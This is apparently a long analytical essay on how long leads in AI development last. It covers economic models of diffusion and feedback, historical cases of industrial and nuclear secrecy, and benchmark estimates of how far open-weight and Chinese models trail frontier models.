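Scarce hardware matters a great deal in this example. If chips were plentiful, even Sytsma's original values would produce a growing lead, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225). The gaps would widen by about 13% a year until deployment outgrew the leader's advantage in chips and hardware became the limit again.

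### How secrecy affects a self-reinforcing lead

In the stable-gap example, secrecy decides whether the lead grows at all. When λx is positive the lead grows anyway, and secrecy mainly affects the speed. Sytsma sets the upper limit for λx with a rough formula:

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The figure 1.4 is the current yearly rate of progress in AI software, measured in natural logarithms, and is equivalent to doubling the useful work from the same chips every six months. *m* is how many times faster software improves once AI automates the research, and *s* is the share of that progress that matters for technology in general. θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy.

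Sytsma uses *m* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.25. These give a λx of about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. At 0.53, the technology gap doubles in 1.3 years. If rivals copied more of the speed-up and θ were 0.05, λx would be about 0.11 and doubling would take over six years. The gap is a logarithm, so each doubling squares the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. Technology twice as good as the follower's becomes four times as good after one doubling and sixteen times as good after two. Both doubling times are illustrations, because nobody has measured θ and Sytsma assumed the value of 0.25.

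The formula also wrongly assumes that the leader's research keeps speeding up as it pulls ahead. If a leader's software improves four times as fast as its rival's, its lead on a log scale grows by a fixed amount each year, but the λx term makes that lead grow in proportion to its own size. With a constant speed-up, a leader that started level with its rival would have technology a hundred times better after about nine years if θ were 0.25, and after about 44 years if θ were 0.05. In either case, cutting θ to a fifth makes the lead grow at a fifth of the rate, so secrecy matters a lot.

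### The simulations

Since most of these values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. In about 20% of runs the gaps were on course to close, whatever the length of the head start. Many of the others diverged very slowly. Those that diverged without reaching a hundredfold income gap ended with the leader only about 30% richer on average.

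Sytsma treats a hundredfold gap between the leader's economy and the follower's as extreme dominance. If the two economies start out equal, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open that gap in 20 years.

| Head start | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
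| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance within 20 years more likely, but it did not change the share of runs that converged. Whether a lead grows depends on diffusion and feedback, and the initial lead affects only how soon the gap becomes large. In this model, a secret that gives a developer an extra year at the start therefore helps less than permanently slowing how fast rivals copy.

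Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 that reached it without such technology, reinvestment in hardware drove 80. The development flywheel drove only two, because rapid deployment soon uses up the available chips. In his summary of the work, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

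He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The most forceful policy, strong "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's technical progress, its learning from deployment and its expansion of hardware. It averted a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8% of the others. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, even at full strength, averted the gap in only 0.8% and 19.3% of those runs, respectively. When the follower acted early enough, strong denial averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs.

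The test's design partly explains the contrast between 11.5% and 92.8%. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the self-reinforcing runs have values as high as 0.50, so the policy can rarely push λx below zero. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive, meaning they assumed self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap. When rivals' copying outweighed self-improvement, only about 5% of runs did, and more than half converged. For a reader who doubts that AI will improve itself faster than rivals can copy it, the 5% figure is more relevant than the headline range of 39% to 62%.

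The terms that matter most for the timing of deployment have the weakest support. Sytsma writes that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and he draws both from 0 to 1. That range is generous to the leader, because λxλz never exceeds 0.108 even at the fastest diffusion he allows, and about two-thirds of random pairs of β and ρ have a product above that. The flywheel therefore favours the leader in most draws whenever hardware is plentiful. He based the lower end of λx on estimates of how quickly research knowledge loses value, typically 15% a year, not how quickly a rival can copy an AI model.

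The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, although feedback through deployment is weaker while people still do much of the work. The model further assumes that the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however far behind it is. He notes that if a wider gap made copying easier, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size.

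The hardware loop in particular applies less well to companies than to economic blocs. A trailing bloc has to pay for most of its data centres out of its own income, so the leader's wealth can shut it out, but a trailing company can raise money from investors, rent chips from a cloud provider and hire the leader's engineers. The hardware loop should therefore be weaker, and copying faster, between companies in one country. Investors might still abandon a company that fell too far behind, but the model has no term for that.

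### The economic case for convergence

Many analysts expect AI leads to erode as earlier technological leads did. Sytsma himself cites Britain's lead in machinery and the United States' lead in semiconductors. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest countries.

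The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors "can and will replicate" a leader's achievements. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years is a very long time in AI, so a follower can take little comfort from that example.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a later RAND study of how to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, gives a more general reason to expect convergence. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, it usually becomes cheaper for others to reproduce over time, because chips improve, training methods need less computing power and know-how spreads. Export controls and similar measures delay the spread by raising the cost, but they may not contain the capability permanently. This applies to a fixed capability, however, so a rival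 that can cheaply reproduce last year's best model may still be a year behind.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan presents a model in which diffusion limits a lead without necessarily ending it. The follower advances at a speed *a* through its own research, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining capability gap each month, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Those two numbers imply that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

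If diffusion is that important, secrecy is valuable. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, a leader that has stopped advancing would stay ahead for about 29 months instead of 12 if it could block all diffusion.

A leader that advances at a steady speed ν keeps its lead as long as ν is at least *a*. The gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ. Halving δ through better secrecy would double that gap, but the gap would still stop growing. In Sytsma's model, the gap can grow without limit because the leader's gains from deployment and income increase with its lead. In the simple version of Gan's model, the leader's speed does not depend on the size of its lead.

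The two models also assume very different rates of copying. Gan's 10.6% a month is equivalent to a λx of about −1.3 a year, more than four times the fastest diffusion in Sytsma's simulations. In the stable-gap case, Gan's rate would make λx(λh + μ) about 0.13, compared with a βμ of 0.010, so the lead would close quickly. The comparison is rough because the models measure capability on different scales. Neither rate comes from observing AI developers, and Gan chose his to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, whether leads grow or shrink could depend almost entirely on which rate is closer to the truth.

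Sytsma responds to the convergence argument by saying that rivals may catch up in capability without catching up in income. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of their cost. The model narrowed the technology gap, but it did not give China more data centres or lead more businesses to use AI.

Some evidence points to large gaps between countries in AI use and investment. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and that use was generally higher in richer countries. It warned that AI could reverse the recent convergence between economies if countries that use it more also gain more productivity. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United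 States, compared with about $50 billion across the European Union. These figures do not show that gaps in deployment and hardware speed up the leader's technical progress, as β requires.

A follower can also fall further behind for a long time while technology spreads. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The inventions of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali, but too slowly to close the gap. The example applies more to countries with little industry than to the leading AI powers, since China is much better placed to adopt new technology than Mali was.

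### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson takes the argument for divergence further in a self-described speculative essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But Davidson argues that once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large as another grows twice as fast and eventually produces almost all of the world's output.

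Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

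Even then, cutting off trade would hurt the leader, since no country makes every component an advanced economy needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break reducing everyone's output to a third. He thinks a country might accept this if its economy were growing fast enough to recover within weeks.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, and many of the new machines would then be built in Germany. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop profitable sales and accept lower income for a time. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this effort would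 most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, extending today's export controls on chips.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He repeated that ideas leak and spread at human speed, so the leader's products would be obsolete by the time rivals' engineers had imitated them. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, especially since someone copying starts with clues. Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining followers with little or no comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining followers that could use AI almost as good as the leader's, or even buy access to the leader's own.

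Their disagreement bears on θ in Sytsma's formula. If the leader keeps its best AI systems to itself, θ will be high because followers have to copy with weaker AI. If the leader sells those systems, θ will fall because followers can use them to copy everything else. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead during very rapid progress could leave followers too far behind to copy in time. But he expected AI software to eventually stop improving so quickly, which would let others catch up while the physical economy was still growing.

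Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, all of which he valued at about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimated that soon after human-level AI arrives, physical capital would take about a year to double, so he thought the company would probably lose its monopoly before it could outgrow the world.

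He later decided that his timeline should have started after a burst of AI self-improvement, when the company would have much better technology for building robots. That made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still bet against it. A company has one advantage over a country here, which is that it can decide for itself which sales would help rivals catch up and refuse to make them.

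## Surveys and history: how long secrets and first-mover leads lasted in other technologies

Neither Sytsma nor Gan took his rate of copying from competing companies. But economists have surveyed manufacturers about copying for decades, and we know from history how long a few national secrets lasted.

### What research managers thought of secrecy

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a 1983 survey of 650 research executives in 130 lines of American manufacturing. The executives rated how effectively different methods protected the advantage from a new product or production process, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey in which 1,478 industrial laboratories estimated the percentage of their recent innovations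 for which each method had worked.

| Method | Products, 1983 (1–7) | Processes, 1983 (1–7) | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Patents against copying | 4.33 | 3.52 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 | 43% | 31% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 | Not asked | Not asked |
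| Manufacturing capability | Not asked | Not asked | 46% | 43% |

In 1983 executives considered secrecy the weakest way to protect products and much weaker than lead time for protecting processes. By 1994 secrecy had caught up with lead time for products and overtaken it for processes. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries covered by both surveys, using only the large firms from their own survey. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change, though one manager told them that low cost was an advantage of secrecy. They noted that a firm can increase secrecy more cheaply and quickly than it can lengthen its lead time.

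In the earlier survey, executives who thought lead time protected processes well tended to think the same of secrecy. For products, strong sales and service efforts were associated with lead time but not with secrecy, perhaps because it is hard for a firm to promote a product heavily while hiding it.

Both surveys record opinions, and neither covers software companies. The first also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excludes most start-ups. The percentages in the second count every innovation equally, whatever its value, so a firm that kept only a tenth of its inventions secret might have been protecting most of their total value. Among the industries closest to AI, computer makers said secrecy worked for 44% of their product innovations and lead time for 61%, while chip makers said secrecy worked for 60% and lead time for 53%.

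### Products, processes and models

Levin and colleagues explained why processes are easier to hide than products. A firm wants to advertise and sell a new product, which lets competitors buy one and take it apart, but it can keep a new process inside the factory. The executives rated reverse engineering at 4.83 as a way to learn about a rival's products and 4.07 as a way to learn about its processes.

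A model behind a paid interface has features of both a product and a process. Customers buy its answers, while the weights and training methods stay on the developer's servers. That makes it mostly a process, which suggests that secrecy should protect it better than it protects a device that buyers can take apart. But the model's answers reveal more than most factory goods do, because a competitor can use them to train a rival model, a technique called distillation.

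Other forms of deployment are easier to classify as products or processes. An open-weight model is a product that anyone can take apart, and a model that only its developer's researchers use is purely a process.

### How long rivals took

The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms on how fast information leaked to rivals. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year. In a three-year project, rivals would therefore learn of the decision a third to half of the way through.

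Copying a product takes time and money even after the imitator knows how it works. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators spent 65% as much money as the innovator and 70% as much time. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed.

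These averages give a rough idea of a typical lead. Suppose a product took three years to develop and a rival learns how it works a year after launch. If copying takes 70% of the original development time, the rival needs about two more years and reaches the market about three years after the innovator. A rival that started when it first heard of the project would reach the market sooner but have less to copy.

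The executives in the 1983 survey gave similar or shorter times. For a major unpatented product, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business, and less than a year in 25. For an ordinary unpatented product, it was a year or less in 85 of the 129.

Ideas seem to spread faster between firms when they are published. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced this spread through citations and found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science, which researchers publish, and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because a citation records when somebody used an idea, which may be years after rivals first knew of it.

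### Whether being first paid

A company can lose its secrets and still keep its customers. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, list four ways in which early entry can produce a lasting advantage:

- The pioneer stays ahead technically, through patents, secrecy or experience.
- It takes scarce resources, such as raw materials or good locations, before anyone else can.
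- Its customers would find it expensive to switch.
- Its product becomes more useful as more people use it.

They add that followers often gain more than pioneers. A follower can let the pioneer educate buyers and make the expensive mistakes, then enter once it is clear which design works. A pioneer may also be slow to replace a product that still sells. Pioneers are easiest to overtake when products improve rapidly and customers largely agree on which is best. Both conditions hold in much of the market for AI models.

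Samsung kept its lead in such a market. It earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, when it had few competitors, and spent them on being first in the next. This is the kind of feedback from deployment that Sytsma's model describes, and it depended on selling early.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out two problems with the data that for years had seemed to show that pioneers usually did well. Pioneers in the most widely used business database had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half of them led their markets. But the database covered only surviving businesses and let them describe themselves, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt and could count successful latecomers as pioneers. Fifty-two percent of the businesses called themselves pioneers.

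Golder and Tellis used articles and books written while each market was young to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. They then checked what had become of each company by 1990.

| | Business database | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | Not counted | 47% |
| Pioneers' average market share | About 29% | 10% |
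| Pioneers still leading | Almost half | 11% |

Survivor bias explains about half of the difference in market share. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, and counting the failures as zero lowers the average to 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mostly to companies wrongly identified as pioneers. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

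Whether a firm counts as a pioneer depends on how its market is defined. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, though it pioneered plain-paper copiers. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the number of pioneers still leading from four to five out of 36, or 14%, which hardly changes the result. A more serious limitation is that Golder and Tellis measured success by market share, so a pioneer that made a fortune in five years and then closed counts as a failure.

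Golder and Tellis also found that "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly, had entered on average 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them failed, and 53% still led in 1990. But the study picked these companies because they had already succeeded, and it did not count firms that waited and never succeeded. Comparing early leaders with pioneers therefore brings back a form of the bias that the study set out to remove, so these figures don't show that waiting is the better strategy.

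Followers have also become faster. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor appeared fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

From the 1770s, Britain used laws to try to keep its new textile industry at home. According to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*, laws of 1774 forbade textile workers to travel to America and banned taking textile machines or plans out of England. Parliament passed more bans in the 1780s. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who recruited textile workers to go abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

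The best-known leak relied on the memory of Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed for America in September 1789, and by December 1790 he had similar machines running in Rhode Island. His American partner already owned copies of British machines but lacked the know-how to make them work properly, which Slater supplied.

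Britain kept an effective lead over America for about 21 years after Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769. America closed the gap 15 months after someone with the right experience left Britain. The power loom spread in a similar way. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills from 1810 to 1812 and had a working loom in Massachusetts by 1814.

Machines got out as well as people. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance for the trip. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), Jeremy concluded that the policy became contradictory and unenforceable. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last controls on machinery in 1843.

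Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth into the 1930s, well over a century after Slater's voyage, so the leaks did not end its lead. It had the mills, the trained workers and the customers, which an emigrant could not reproduce from memory. The bans may have delayed competitors by some years, but Britain's large-scale use of the machines did far more to keep it ahead.

### The American nuclear monopoly

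The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Kokotajlo used those four years as evidence that secrets can be kept even from spies. The details offer less support for secrecy, and for the idea that a monopoly brings dominance.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of it. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they tested the American one first because they knew it worked, and tested theirs in 1951. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, so spying saved two or three years at most.

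The United States itself revealed the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb. Before August 1945, Soviet leaders had intelligence reports about a bomb but only a modest programme to build one. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with almost unlimited resources. That same month, the American government published an official account of its bomb project that explained in general terms which methods had succeeded.

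Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, largely because it was short of uranium. Its troops found around 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which the bomb designer Yulii Khariton later said had saved about a year. The first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium started only in 1948.

American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

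During its atomic monopoly, the United States had few weapons. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, with a few dozen aircraft able to carry them. Many scientists had gone home after the war, and plutonium production had problems. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of Europe.

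American leaders were also unwilling to start a war with a recent ally. The Soviet leadership seems to have counted on that when it blockaded West Berlin for almost a year while only the United States had the bomb. A larger arsenal might have changed the military estimate, though probably not the reluctance. The monopoly had some deterrent value, but it ended before the United States had built enough bombs to make it decisive.

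### What carries over to AI

The surveyed firms worked on projects that took years. A secret kept for a year protects a small part of a drug's commercial life, but it could outlast an AI model's time at the frontier. Kokotajlo argued that leaks still spread only as fast as people gossip and change jobs. If so, AI developers benefit more from each secret than the manufacturers did.

But copying itself is probably much faster in AI. Mansfield's imitation costs include building plants and starting up production, and a chemical company that learned a rival's process often needed a new factory to use it. An AI developer can use a rival's method in the data centres it already has. *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* (Léveillé, 2019) argued that most AI secrets cannot be kept for long, citing a model that OpenAI withheld in February 2019. By August, two recent master's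 graduates had recreated something similar. AI researchers published far more of their methods then, and a small team could afford the computing power, so the example is weak evidence of how long a frontier developer's secrets last today.

The role of staff carries over better to AI. Executives in the 1983 survey rated hiring a rival's researchers at about 4 out of 7 as a way of learning its technology, behind independent research at about 5. The average doesn't reflect cases like Slater's, in which one experienced person made useless copies work. Britain could not stop such people from emigrating even by threatening them with prison, and an AI researcher can often join a competitor without relocating.

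AI is more like the atomic bomb than like cotton spinning because it depends on a scarce physical input, advanced chips. Samuel Slater could have his spinning machines built from local wood and iron. A country that steals a training method but cannot buy advanced chips is in roughly the position of the Soviet Union when it had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb but too little uranium.

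## Measurement: how far rivals trail on public benchmarks

The manufacturers in the surveys usually led by a year or more. AI developers' leads are shorter, and they are easier to observe because outsiders can give the same tests to every released model. Several organisations now do this and publish the gap in months as an estimate of the clock-time lead.

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private, or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed.

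### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in a period, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time from that date to the day in question is that day's lag, and Epoch AI averages the daily lags.

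For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best score in the world had been about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

The scores are uncertain, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older model if the open model beats the older one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, its lag would be a little over four months.

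The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Without a successor, Kimi K2.6's five-month lag would have grown to more than six months by the end of May.

### Epoch's estimates since 2023

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded to three in its headline). Its estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. The increase is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the 90% interval for the first estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch had switched from averaging over capability levels to averaging over days. Its definition of catching up makes a bigger difference, since the 2026 lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

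The lag varies a lot around the averages. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, and it stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was again behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. For this comparison, Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so small revisions to the scores can change whether a model counts as having caught up. In the original scores, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. By May 2026, revisions had narrowed the gap to 0.8 points, so the two models counted as equal.

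### The latest results

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models' lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

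Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap. When it came out in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see) on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That ranking led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models got to step 28.5. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest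 American models did so in 20 on average. Both sets of results may be right, since a model can be excellent at designing web pages but mediocre at hacking.

The figures from autumn 2026 mostly concern particular skills:

- Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.
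- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, likened the same model to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier.
- On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an October model from Moonshot matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. That is a lag of four months, or five counting from November, when Moonshot released the weights.

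In July, AISI warned that open models might not match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. These results suggest open models largely did within about half a year.

### Gaps between American companies

The closest competitor to a leading American AI developer is usually another American company. On 30 April 2026, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on Artificial Analysis' own index. The best models from Google and Anthropic scored 57, and the best open-weight models scored 54.

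Epoch's scores are dated, so the gap between models can be measured in months. The table counts a model as behind from the day any other model first scored higher, without allowing for uncertainty.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Date of first higher score before release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | None | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | None | None |
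| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | 19 February 2026 | 1.8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 2.0 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

Google's lead in February lasted two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. On these scores, OpenAI and Google took first place from each other four times between 18 November and 5 March. Some margins were a fraction of a point, so the exact order means little. But a company that leads its American rivals by a few weeks has far less time to profit from a new capability than the seven-month gap between countries suggests.

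### Why the methods disagree

The estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, but calculated a lag of only two months from the benchmarks DeepSeek itself had reported. On the Artificial Analysis index the lag was 2.2 months, according to the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

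| Tests | Closed model used for comparison | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

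Public benchmarks can show a smaller gap between developers than private ones do. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. One likely reason is that developers train for well-known tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

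Some public tests have also become too easy to separate the models. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so judging all models by one fixed set is a mistake. Votes on Arena probably have a similar weakness, because two models can both answer an ordinary request well even if one is much better at hard tasks.

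*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on each of 17 benchmarks separately, rather than combining the tests into an index. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Recent gaps were four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

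The private figure may be too high. The first model to cross a threshold often gets there partly by luck, and evaluators test more closed models, which gives closed developers more chances. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Some "private" tests are also not fully private. For example, OpenAI funded one of the mathematics benchmarks and has access to most of its problems.

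Missing scores can make the gap look too long, if nobody tested the first open model that could have passed a threshold, or too short, if the best closed model was run on too few public tests to receive an index score. The threshold method also records a gap only once an open model has caught up, so it would miss a recent leap by closed models.

The sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. The threshold study found that it had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had shrunk in hacking. *Prediction*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, found that the average lag over 18 sets of tests had stayed just under five months. But the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown. The newsletter Interconnects also points out that an average can hide a large difference on a single test.

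A lag of six to eight months in general ability seems more believable than one of two to four, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months and GLM-5.2 by six. A developer whose advantage is in coding should expect a shorter lead.

### What a lag in months means for capability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, if a rival follows the same path *t* months behind the leader,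 the leader's time horizon is 2^(*t*/3.6) times the rival's.

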